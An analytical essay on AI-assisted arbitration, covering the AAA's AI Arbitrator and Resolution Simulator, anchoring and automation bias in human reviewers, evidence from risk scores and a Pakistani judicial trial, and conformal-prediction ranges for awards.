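Arbitrus charges $5,000 for a business claim of up to $75,000. The AAA charges half as much for a claim with no counterclaim, and its fee includes a human arbitrator. So at today's prices, a business with a small claim can get a cheap AI-assisted award without giving up human review.

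### The Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a second tool in March 2026, the Resolution Simulator, which is easy to confuse with the AI Arbitrator. One party uploads its documents, and the software predicts how an arbitrator might decide, using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. No human arbitrator issues the prediction, and it is not binding. The law firm Dechert expected the simulator to become available in June for construction and commercial disputes.

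The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the Simulator as a tool for planning, assessing a case and preparing to settle. The AI Arbitrator also has a non-binding version, but in that version both parties take part and a human issues the advisory award.

A forecast based on one side's documents can easily be too favorable to that side. If the flooring subcontractor uploads its invoices and photographs but leaves out the contractor's complaints, the Simulator might predict an award of $24,000. The contractor could upload its repair bills and get a much lower figure. Each side would then have a forecast from a respected institution as a reason not to settle. A careful lawyer would avoid this by also entering the other side's best arguments and being honest about the client's weak points.

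The Simulator could also affect real cases. Suttle and Lillis found that better-written arguments won more often before every AI judge they tested. A contractor could run three versions of its argument through the Simulator, see which produces the best forecast and file that one with the AI Arbitrator. Because the two tools share their reasoning, that version should also do well in the draft award. The subcontractor could do the same, so the advantage would go to whichever company had more time and money to test its arguments.

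Parties can practise on other AI models anyway, and Didia notes that they already use AI to simulate outcomes. Offering everyone the same tool might be fairer than leaving simulation to those who can build their own. The AAA could reduce the problem further by limiting how many times a party can simulate the same dispute.

### Correcting or deciding

The main objection to draft and review is that the human corrects an answer instead of working one out. The AAA's rules come close to describing it that way, since the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. By the time the arbitrator considers the flooring dispute, the software has already summarised the evidence, listed the issues and explained how it would resolve them. If its list omits whether the contractor waived its right to written notice during the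 phone call, she has to think of the question herself. Under the AAA's own guidelines, AI must not replace arbitrators' analysis of the facts and law, which is hard to reconcile with a process in which the AI's analysis comes first.

Some lawmakers and judges share the concern. In January 2026, the California Senate voted to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI.

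The AAA replies that a human always decides the case and remains responsible for finding and fixing the AI's mistakes. It also trains the arbitrators to review AI-generated analyses. This settles who is formally in charge, but the objection is about what the arbitrator will do in practice. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on its website, acknowledges the fear that arbitrators will "just rubber-stamp the AI decision" but prefers to believe that they will be extra vigilant because they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first arbitrators, who know that the profession is watching, but it's less likely to be true of someone reviewing a two-hundredth draft after finding nothing wrong in the last fifty.

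A better answer is that the workflow has the arbitrator edit the issues and respond to the analysis before she reaches the amounts, which gives her several chances to notice mistakes in the reasoning. Her role is closer to supervising a junior lawyer than to proofreading. If she decides early on that the contractor gave proper notice, the AI can take that into account when it writes the draft.

The software did not always enforce that order. In July 2026 the American Arbitration Association fixed a fault that had let arbitrators continue to the award amounts without giving the required feedback on the key issues. It also fixed a fault that could base an award on an unfinished analysis. Even when the software works, it can check only that an arbitrator has entered some feedback, so the single word "agreed" would pass.

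The same release notes list faults that the AAA had not yet fixed. In some cases, the page of case highlights could wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page might think the flooring subcontractor had offered no argument, a mistake she would see immediately if she opened the file. The AAA asked users who saw this error to contact it so that it could confirm the arbitrator had everything. Bugs in new software shouldn't be given too much weight, and there is no sign that any of these changed an award. But human reviewers are there to catch such errors, and they can do so only by reading the original documents.

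The fee limits how much of the arbitrator's reading time the parties are paying for. At $500 an hour, the rate that Gandall and colleagues assume for a human arbitrator, the $5,000 paid in the flooring dispute would buy ten hours if the AAA kept none of it. They estimate that an efficient arbitrator needs 21 hours for a claim of this size. A documents-only case with a short file should take much less, so ten hours could be plenty. But the AAA doesn't publish the arbitrator's share, and if it is a fixed sum, every extra hour she spends checking the draft lowers her hourly pay.

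The objection would be much weaker if the arbitrator read the submissions and recorded a provisional winner and amount before the platform showed her the AI's analysis. She might write down $18,000, see that the AI's draft awards $15,000, and then decide whether she had missed something. This would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save, but it would ensure that a human had considered the case independently. The AAA would also learn how often its arbitrators disagree with the AI and how often they then defer to it.

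## How an AI proposal changes the human's decision

When the arbitrator opens a draft awarding the flooring subcontractor $15,000, she sees both an amount and a decision about who was right. Seeing the amount first can pull her own estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. She may also accept the machine's decision without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, or make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer.

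### How a number pulls an award

In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African states in the United Nations. The estimates moved towards the number on the wheel, even though it was irrelevant to the question.

Irrelevant numbers affect judges too. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an experiment in which judges set a fine for a noisy business named after its address, either Roadhouse 58 or Roadhouse 11,866. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges fined the latter exactly $11,866. In another experiment, administrative judges set compensation for a worker's distress, and their average award doubled if the worker mentioned a television court show in which someone had won $415,300.

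The best test on arbitrators took place at a conference in Miami in 2014. Franck and colleagues (2017), in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, analysed answers from 262 people who had served as international arbitrators and had decided 35 cases on average. Ninety-eight of them answered a question about a dispute in which a state had stopped a developer from using its beachfront land. Both sides agreed that the state owed compensation, so the arbitrators had to decide only how much. The state's expert valued the land at $1 million in both versions of the question, while the developer's expert valued it at $10 million in one and $50 million in the other. The average award was $5.8 million in the first version and $24.8 million in the second.

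An expert's valuation is evidence, so it should have some influence. But in both versions the average award was about halfway between the two experts' figures, which suggests that the arbitrators had little other sense of the land's value. Only two chose the exact midpoint, while 26 adopted the developer's figure and 13 the state's. An AI's draft would give arbitrators like these another figure to adopt, one that comes from neither side.

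Franck and colleagues report that irrelevant numbers also influenced arbitrators in a second dispute, but that effect was much weaker. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) calculated that awards in the two versions of the beachfront case differed by 1.75 standard deviations. In the second dispute, high and low irrelevant numbers produced differences of only 0.03 and 0.36 standard deviations.

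Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In the 19 studies with a control group, seeing a number moved legal decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none. If arbitrators' awards in the flooring dispute had a standard deviation of $4,000, this effect would move an award by about $2,300. The true effect may be smaller, because three-quarters of the participants in the 29 studies had no legal training and there were signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

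Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and how to prevent it depends on which theory is right. One theory is that people first consider whether the number could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind and makes contrary facts easier to overlook. A draft award would strengthen this effect because it supplies supporting facts along with the number. The arbitrator could resist by searching the file for evidence against the draft. The other theory is that the number changes how large or small other amounts seem, without changing people's beliefs about the facts. In that case, studying the evidence harder might not help, and the arbitrator would need to settle on a figure before seeing the AI's.

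The flooring dispute should be less prone to anchoring than a claim for pain and suffering, which has no natural price. The arbitrator can compare each line of the contractor's $9,000 repair bill with the photographs and decide whether it was reasonable. But a draft that shows only a single $9,000 deduction may make this check seem unnecessary.

The AI's own figure may also be anchored. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave an AI model the total of two dice before a shoplifting case. Its decisions shifted in the same direction as those of legal professionals in an earlier dice experiment. The AI Arbitrator could therefore start from the contractor's $9,000 and adjust it too little. The human arbitrator would then mistake a figure anchored to the contractor's claim for an independent opinion.

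### When it makes sense to follow the machine

Moving towards an AI's figure isn't always a bias. If the AI is usually accurate, an arbitrator who ignores its figure throws away information. Suppose she would award $18,000 and the AI proposes $15,000. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the average error is smallest when the AI's figure gets the weight

w = h² / (h² + m²)

where h is the typical size of her errors and m the typical size of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, each figure should count for half, which gives $16,500. If her typical error is $2,000 and the AI's is $4,000, the AI's figure should get a weight of 0.2, which gives $17,400.

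*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured similar weights in experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's figure in front of them. In their final estimates, the experts gave the two figures about equal weight, with slightly more on their own. Equal weighting would be sensible if the experts and the AI were equally accurate. But the experts moved towards the AI's figure even when it was worse than their own, so they had trouble recognising when to ignore it.

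On most legal questions, a reviewer can't average her answer with the AI's. If the question is whether the contractor gave notice of the defects, she has to keep the AI's answer or replace it, even if she is unsure. Her changes help only if they correct more decisions than they spoil. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If she corrects 60 of these but spoils 90 of the 900 sound drafts, 130 awards will be wrong, 30 more than if she had signed every draft unread.

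The accuracy lost when judges override an AI grows as the AI improves. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 gave the answer the case was designed to have in every run, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. If that answer was right, judges who replaced GPT-5's decision whenever they disagreed with it would lower accuracy from 100 percent to 52 percent.

### What judges did with risk scores

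Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Most of the evidence on how judges respond to algorithmic advice comes from these scores, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews it.

Early laboratory studies mostly used ordinary people instead of judges. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that seeing an algorithm's prediction made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm, so their departures from its advice must have done more harm than good. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that year, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

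The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but they made both kinds of error about as often as without it. The 70 percent doesn't measure the score's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without seeing it.

Other studies have found that judges frequently override the scores, with mixed results. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they picked up useful facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Tulane University's *AI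 sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a similar pattern across more than 50,000 convictions in the state. Judges who used the scores imposed markedly less jail time overall but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show little sign of relying too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. This is good evidence that people don't automatically obey a computer, but there are several reasons to expect arbitrators to defer more to a draft award.

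Bail judges often have information that the algorithm lacks. They may see the defendant in person and hear from lawyers, while many risk scores use only a few facts, such as age and criminal record. In a documents-only arbitration, the arbitrator and the AI read the same file, so she has less reason to think she has information it lacks. Risk scores are also only moderately accurate. In a review of six pretrial tools, results fell between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge has good reason to overrule such a tool, but a fluent AI-drafted award with citations looks more like the work of a competent colleague.

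Accepting a risk score saves a judge little work, because she still has to make and explain the decision. An arbitrator who accepts a draft award is nearly finished, but if she rejects its main finding, she may have to rewrite the reasons. She may also fear being blamed for changing the draft. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people who are reluctant to depart from a recommendation because they see it as the default. An arbitrator who changes a proposed $15,000 to $18,000 has chosen the figure herself, while one who leaves it can blame the AI if it turns out to be wrong.

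Trials that show advice in only some cases may also understate how much a human would defer to it in a system like the AI Arbitrator, where every case has a draft. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. This effect is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it's plausible.

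Criminal studies are least useful for predicting how an AI proposal changes the amount of an award. A bail judge usually chooses among a few options, while an arbitrator can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Researchers can also check later whether a released defendant missed court, but they have no comparable way to check whether the floor repairs should have cost $6,000 or $9,000. The anchoring experiments are a better guide to amounts, even though their numbers came from people or chance rather than an AI.

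### A language model in Pakistan's courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of a language model with judges. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lessons on using it in their work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the other 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT.

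Access alone had little effect on the judges' habits. Judges who took the general course logged in about 10 times more than the control group and sent 25 prompts, while those who received the specific training logged in 56 times more and sent 212.

In nearly 60 percent of the logged prompts, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have reached a conclusion already and asked JudgeGPT to write or edit the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated part of the judging itself by asking for the right decision, the reasoning or a whole opinion from little input. The trained judges sent a little over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, so on average each may have delegated something important about once a week.

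The specific training, which taught judges to watch for invented citations and check sources, seems to have changed the order in which they worked. Afterwards, they relied more on the tool to carry out decisions they had already made and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify. A judge who decides first and then asks for a draft gets help with the writing without seeing a proposed result. With the AI Arbitrator, by contrast, the AI analyzes the case before the human does.

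Mehmood and colleagues also found that a court where about 20 percent of the judges had received JudgeGPT and training resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year than one where none had. That increase looks too large to come from the tool alone. If the trained judges produced all of it, each would have resolved over 30 percent more cases. But they sent only about five prompts a week, and the average judge decides about 27 cases in that time. The researchers randomised judges, not courts, so other differences between courts could explain part of the increase.

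Faster work did not seem to lower quality, but the measures of quality are weak. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent. Many people who lose wrongly never appeal, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. A GPT model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the training. It chose the later opinion as better 59 percent of the time for trained judges with JudgeGPT and 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other, which supports the measure. But the later opinions also contained more AI-written text, and a GPT model may favor that style. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o comfortably passed AI-written judgments that human examiners had failed.

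The trial didn't test whether an AI's proposal changes who wins or how much they receive. It could have done so by showing half the judges a draft favouring one side and the other half a draft favouring the other. No one seems to have published such an experiment with arbitrators either.

Ordinary use won't soon show how an AI proposal changes the human's decision. A December 2025 survey of US federal judges drew 112 responses from a sample of 502, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that fewer than 5 percent used AI to inform or make decisions. A late-2024 survey of professional arbitrators drew 219 responses, and Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* sums up their use of AI tools as "Not so much, at least not yet."

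### When 98 percent of drafts go through unchanged

Suppose the AAA reported that its arbitrators had signed 980 of 1,000 drafts without changing them. This could mean that the system was excellent and the arbitrators checked its drafts carefully, or that they signed without really checking.

| | Careful reviewers | Absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts signed unchanged | 980 | 980 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 20 | 100 |
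| What the 20 changes do | Correct all the serious errors | Improve the wording |
| Wrong awards issued | 0 | 100 |

Publishing how often arbitrators change the AI's proposal is therefore useful only with more detail. The AAA could at least count changes to the winner, the amount and the wording separately. Even then, arbitrators who knew the figures were public might make small, pointless changes to look diligent.

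The AAA could distinguish the two groups more reliably by planting errors in test drafts disguised as new cases. An arbitrator who normally catches 80 percent of serious errors would find at least six of ten planted ones about 97 percent of the time, while one who normally catches 20 percent would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Ten test cases per arbitrator would therefore be enough to identify the worst reviewers, though not to rank the good ones. The AAA should also include some sound drafts, because an arbitrator who rejected everything would find every planted error.

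Researchers have used this method outside law. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* describes an experiment in which workers made predictions with an AI's advice, some of which the researchers had reversed. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction, and those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed advice. The experiment shows that researchers can measure how well people check advice by planting errors in it, but making a choice in seconds is very different from reading a construction file.

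### Writing down a figure first

Suppose the arbitrator in the flooring dispute records her own decision before she sees the AI's analysis. She writes that the subcontractor used too little adhesive, that $6,000 of the repair bill was for relaying the boards, and that the other $3,000 was for repainting walls the floor did not touch. Her provisional award is $24,000 minus $6,000, or $18,000.

She then opens the draft and sees $15,000. Because she recorded her reasons as well as her figure, she can trace the whole difference to the paint. If the draft cites a photograph she missed that shows adhesive on the walls, she should change her award to $15,000. If the AI simply accepted the contractor's bill, she should stay at $18,000. An award of $16,500 would be a warning sign, because she would have to explain why the subcontractor owes half the cost of the painting. Evidence of damage to half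 the walls might justify that, but a wish to compromise with the AI would not.

The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but mixed. According to *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, two sets of experiments, including Green and Chen's, found that people follow advice less when they make a provisional judgment before seeing it, but following it less helps only when the advice is bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment, whose original researchers had found little difference between deciding before and after seeing the advice. The reanalysis suggests that deciding first can bring people's overall reliance on an AI closer to the right level, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

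An arbitrator might also become attached to her first figure and ignore the photograph. An arbitrator in a hurry could write down any number to unlock the draft. Requiring a short reason for each part of the award would make this harder.

The American Arbitration Association could calculate how far an arbitrator moved towards the AI's proposal in each case by comparing her first figure, the AI's figure and the final award. If she started at $18,000, the AI proposed $15,000 and she awarded $16,500, she moved half the distance. If she moved just as far towards drafts with planted errors as towards sound ones, she would be following the AI without judging its work.

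### Showing arguments without a result

The AI could also avoid anchoring the arbitrator by giving the best case for each side without proposing a result. The arbitrator would get one page explaining why the contractor should pay the full $24,000 and another explaining why it should deduct $9,000. She would save some time organising the evidence but would still have to choose.

This design hasn't been tested directly on arbitrators, and the AI would still influence them even if it gave no answer. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* quotes a researcher who warns that a model doing "research and case analysis" still shapes people's decisions. If the AI wrote a stronger page for the contractor, the arbitrator might lean that way without noticing. The two pages would also contain numbers, and a second number doesn't reliably cancel the first one's effect. In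 an experiment by Stein and Drouin that Bystranowski and colleagues include, an anchor's effect was no smaller when someone countered it than when everyone ignored it, though the groups were small.

### Giving reviewers enough time

All of these designs depend on the arbitrator having time to read the file. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts' estimates seemed to shift more toward the AI's figure under time pressure, and the workers in the experiment Collins describes rejected bad advice less often when they had fewer seconds to decide. Limiting each arbitrator's caseload is therefore a sensible precaution, especially since the American Arbitration Association expects the AI Arbitrator to increase the volume of cases.

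These experiments don't show where the limit should be. An arbitrator might review ten short files a week as carefully as five, or become careless after three. The AAA could find out by giving arbitrators with light and heavy caseloads the same drafts containing planted errors and comparing how many errors each group catches.

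## A range of awards set by AI within which the human must choose

An arbitrator who may change anything in an AI's draft can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace a sound figure with a bad one. A binding range limits how far she can go wrong. The AI computes the lowest and highest awards allowed in the case, and she is meant to read the file and choose an amount between them. She can't simply sign, because the AI hasn't picked an amount, but she could still choose the middle of the range without reading anything.

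No arbitration provider seems to use AI to set a range of awards within which the human must choose. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator lets the human change any figure, and the output of its Resolution Simulator is not binding. The evidence on binding ranges therefore comes from statistics, from experiments in which people labelled pictures or fought simulated wildfires, and from older limits on human deciders, such as final-offer arbitration and sentencing guidelines.

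### Computing a range from past awards

Suppose a provider has 1,500 past construction awards, about as many as the AAA used to train its system. It holds back 199 at random and trains a model on the rest. For any case, the model predicts a low amount that about 5 percent of awards should fall below and a high amount that about 5 percent should exceed. Statisticians call these amounts quantiles and the technique quantile regression.

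The model learns the low amount from unequal penalties. If the real award is $1,000 above the predicted low amount, the penalty is 0.05 × $1,000, or $50. If it is $1,000 below, the penalty is 0.95 × $1,000, or $950. The total penalty is smallest when 19 awards fall above the prediction for every one below it, so that 5 percent fall below. For the high amount, the 0.05 and 0.95 switch places.

Predicted quantiles can be very inaccurate in new cases. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) cites research in which ranges meant to contain 95 percent of outcomes sometimes contained fewer than half. To correct this, the paper proposes measuring the model's errors on cases not used to train it and adjusting every range accordingly.

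The provider runs its model on the 199 held-out cases and gives each a score for how far the real award fell outside the predicted range:

score = the larger of (low − award) and (award − high)

An award inside the range gets a negative score, equal to its distance from the nearer end. Three of the 199 might look like this:

| Predicted range | Real award | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $30,000 | $33,000 | $3,000 |
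| $4,000 to $9,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $11,000 to $19,000 | $15,500 | −$3,500 |

The provider then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the score Q in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out awards and a is the share of cases the range may miss. With 199 held-out awards and a miss rate of 10 percent, Q is the 180th smallest score, because 200 × 0.9 = 180.

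Suppose Q is $1,500. The provider lowers the bottom of every new range by $1,500 and raises the top by the same amount. If the model predicts quantiles of $11,000 and $17,000 for the flooring dispute, the arbitrator gets a range of $9,500 to $18,500.

The method works because, if the flooring dispute comes from the same pool as the 199 old cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 200th. In 180 of those 200 positions, the adjusted range contains the award an arbitrator would have made, so the chance that it does is 90 percent. Romano and colleagues prove that this coverage is at least 90 percent however poor the underlying model is, and at most 90.5 percent if no two scores are equal. A poor model needs wider ranges to reach that coverage.

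Many arbitration awards are exactly zero or exactly the sum claimed, so equal scores are likely, and these can make the ranges wider than necessary. If the model's original ranges were too wide, Q can be negative, and the adjustment then narrows them.

*Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the method gives every case a range of the same width. With quantile regression, a dispute over one unpaid invoice could get a range $4,000 wide, while the range for the flooring dispute is $9,000 wide. The AI would then decide more of the routine case and less of the messy one. Romano and colleagues tested eleven datasets, none of them about legal disputes, and found that quantile regression also made the ranges from neural networks about 35 percent narrower on average, with the same coverage.

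A provider would probably work with shares of the sum at stake instead of dollars, since a $1,500 adjustment is half of a $3,000 claim but only 0.3% of a $500,000 one. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) studies quantities that, like these shares, have a fixed minimum and maximum. In its simulations, small samples tended to produce needlessly wide ranges, and the biggest improvement came as the sample grew from 50 cases to 100. A large provider could gather 100 cases for ordinary construction disputes but perhaps not for rare kinds.

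### What 90 percent coverage promises

Coverage of 90 percent means that if the provider gave many similar cases to arbitrators like those in its archive, the range would contain the amount they awarded nine times in ten. The right award may still fall outside the range. If past arbitrators routinely accepted inflated repair bills, a range could meet its coverage target exactly and still be too low for most subcontractors.

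The promised coverage is also an average over all cases, so it can be much lower for some groups than for others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claimants have lawyers. The range contains the award an arbitrator would have made for 760 of them (95 percent), but for only 140 of the 200 claimants without lawyers (70 percent). That is 900 cases in total, so the provider could truthfully advertise 90 percent coverage even though the range would miss that award for 30 percent of claimants without lawyers.

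*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) therefore reports coverage within groups of cases as well as overall. A provider could also calculate a separate Q for people without lawyers. But if only 40 of its 199 held-out awards involve such people, their true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 97 percent, compared with about 86 to 94 percent for a range based on all 199 awards.

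The misses can also fall on one side, because the basic method limits how many awards fall outside the range but not how they split between too high and too low. All 100 misses in 1,000 cases could be awards above the ceiling, and then the limit would hurt only claimants. Romano and colleagues offer a version that adjusts each end separately, so that at most 5 percent of awards fall below the floor and at most 5 percent above the ceiling. In their tests, this made the ranges from neural networks about 13 percent wider. The extra width seems worth accepting in arbitration, where a ceiling set too low always hurts claimants.

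All of this holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. A new law on withholding payment could suddenly make the archive of past awards misleading. The mix of cases could also change if contractors, knowing that the range follows past awards, settle ordinary disputes and arbitrate only the unusual ones, for which the range is least reliable.

### When the arbitrator finds no defects

Suppose the arbitrator notices a photograph showing that the contractor left the slab wet. She concludes that the subcontractor's work was sound and that the contractor owes the full $24,000. But the top of the range is $18,500. The subcontractor loses $5,500, and the arbitrator has to sign an award that contradicts her own findings.

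The range may still be sound. Arbitrators may have deducted something for defects in most disputes that look like this one, and the flooring dispute could be one of the 10 percent that the range misses. But one of the main reasons to have a person read the file is that she may find an unusual fact that changes the result. A binding range lets her use what she learns to choose among ordinary awards, but prevents her from going outside the range when such a fact calls for it.

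The bottom of the range is too permissive. If both companies' claims succeed in full, the award is $15,000. An award of $9,500 makes sense only if part of the subcontractor's own claim also fails, yet the range allows it whatever the arbitrator finds. She still needs to give reasons for her figure, because being inside the range doesn't justify it.

It would be better to apply the range after the arbitrator has decided whether the subcontractor finished the work and whether it caused the defects. If it finished the work and caused no defects, the award is $24,000 and no range is needed. If it did cause them, the AI could give a range for the repair cost, computed only from past cases in which arbitrators found defects. Deducting a range of $5,500 to $9,000 from the $24,000 would produce an award of $15,000 to $18,500.

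This gives the AI much less power, since it can no longer rule out the finding that determines most of the sum awarded. It also needs better data, because the archive would have to record what each arbitrator found on each issue, and many awards give only brief reasons and a total.

### When awards cluster at zero and the full sum

In other disputes, the amount is clear and the parties disagree about whether anyone owes it. Suppose the subcontractor claims $24,000 for a floor that a site manager ordered by phone, and the contractor replies that the manager had no authority to order it. There is no counterclaim. An arbitrator would almost always award everything or nothing. The model's estimates might look like this:

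| Award | Estimated probability | In a two-part set? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | Yes |
| $1 to $8,000 | 2% | No |
| $8,001 to $16,000 | 3% | No |
| $16,001 to $23,999 | 5% | No |
| $24,000 | 42% | Yes |

A single range has to run from $0 to $24,000 to contain 90 percent of likely awards, so it rules out nothing. It also makes $12,000 look like a sensible middle figure, although hardly any arbitrator would award it. A set containing only $0 and $24,000 covers just as many of the likely awards and excludes the compromises between them.

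*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for choosing among separate answers, which is much like the earlier calculation. Every possible answer gets a score, such as one minus its estimated probability, that rises as the probability falls. The provider scores the real awards in its 199 held-out cases and takes the 180th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.9, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 10 percent. In the dispute about the site manager, only the two extremes qualify.

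A two-part set represents the possible awards more accurately than a single range, but a small difference in probability can still decide liability. The arbitrator may reject the claim if the model estimates an 11 percent chance of "nothing", but she must order the contractor to pay if the estimate is 9 percent. Similarly, the lower end of a range built from quantiles can jump from zero to nearly $24,000 when a small probability shrinks slightly. Few models estimate probabilities well enough to justify letting two percentage points decide liability. It is again safer to leave liability to the arbitrator and limit only the amount.

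### Binding, presumptive and advisory ranges

The provider also has to decide what happens when the arbitrator wants to award an amount outside the range. The table shows the options for an arbitrator who thinks the subcontractor should get $24,000 when the AI's range is $9,500 to $18,500.

| Type of range | Highest possible award | What leaving the range requires |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | $18,500 | Not allowed |
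| Presumptive | $24,000 | Written reasons |
| Advisory | $24,000 | Nothing |

The effect of a presumptive range depends on how strictly the provider checks the arbitrator's reasons for leaving it. If nobody reads them, the arbitrator can just write "unusual facts", and the range is in effect advisory. If the provider can send the award back until the reasons satisfy it, an arbitrator who wants to finish the case may treat the range as binding. Between these extremes, the reasons can show the provider what its model overlooks, for example if twenty arbitrators leave the range because of wet slabs.

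An advisory range leaves the arbitrator free, but its two figures may still influence her through anchoring.

Whether the range should bind the arbitrator depends on how often she would be right to leave it and how often she would be wrong. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 cases the right award lies outside the range, and that arbitrators who could leave it would get 70 of those cases right. A binding range turns all 70 into errors. It improves accuracy only if it prevents more than 70 errors in the other 900 cases, so arbitrators who could leave the range would have to do so wrongly in about 8 percent of those cases.

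A presumptive range is meant to keep the 70 good departures and discourage the bad ones. This should work if arbitrators find it easier to write convincing reasons when they are right than when they are wrong. That is plausible, although a skilled lawyer can write convincing reasons for almost anything. Asking for reasons takes little work, while a binding range can force an arbitrator to make an award they believe is wrong. A presumptive range therefore seems the better choice until someone shows that arbitrators often leave the range for bad reasons.

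### How the width divides the decision

The provider chooses the coverage, which affects the width of the range. If the 199 held-out cases produced the scores below, the same model could give the flooring arbitrator any of five ranges, depending on the coverage. The last column compares each range's width with the $33,000 span of possible awards.

| Coverage | Rank of Q | Q | Range | Share of possible awards |
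|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100th | −$1,500 | $12,500 to $15,500 | 9% |
| 80% | 160th | $400 | $10,600 to $17,400 | 21% |
| 90% | 180th | $1,500 | $9,500 to $18,500 | 27% |
| 95% | 190th | $3,000 | $8,000 to $20,000 | 36% |
| 99% | 198th | $7,000 | $4,000 to $24,000 | 61% |

A narrower range leaves more of the decision to the AI, and if the range shrank to a single figure, the AI would in effect set the award. At 50 percent coverage, the arbitrator can move the award by only $3,000, and in half of all cases an arbitrator like those in the archive would have chosen an amount outside the range. At 99 percent, she can award the full $24,000, but the range does little to restrain a careless arbitrator.

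Coverage determines how much of the decision a human keeps, though a provider might leave it to its engineers because it can look like a technical setting. A provider could truthfully advertise that a human arbitrator chooses the amount in every case, even if the arbitrator can only choose an amount from $12,500 to $15,500.

The human's share of the decision can also shrink without anyone choosing to reduce it. A more accurate model can reach the same coverage with a narrower range, so an upgrade might replace a range of $9,500 to $18,500 with one of $12,000 to $16,500, both labeled 90 percent. The loss of freedom may be worthwhile if the new model is better at finding the right award. But if it is only better at predicting what past arbitrators did, the upgrade forces the human to follow their habits more closely.

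### Experiments in which people had to choose from the AI's options

Researchers have tested this kind of limit outside law. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed a system in which an AI narrows a list of possible answers and a person must choose from the shorter list, but left tests with real experts to later work. *conformal prediction and people* (2024), a blog post by a researcher in the field, still cited only a "handful of controlled studies" of how people use such lists.

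Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez had 2,751 people identify objects in distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers. Some people had to choose from the AI's list, while others could also give an answer that wasn't on it. De Toni and colleagues report that those who could go outside the list did worse. They sometimes found a right answer that the list had left out, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list.

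This is the best available evidence for a binding range over an advisory one. It fits the calculation about free arbitrators, since people's good departures from the list were too rare to make up for their mistakes. But identifying a blurred object takes seconds, and the participants didn't have to justify their answers. An arbitrator who has read a whole file and written out her findings may be much better at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

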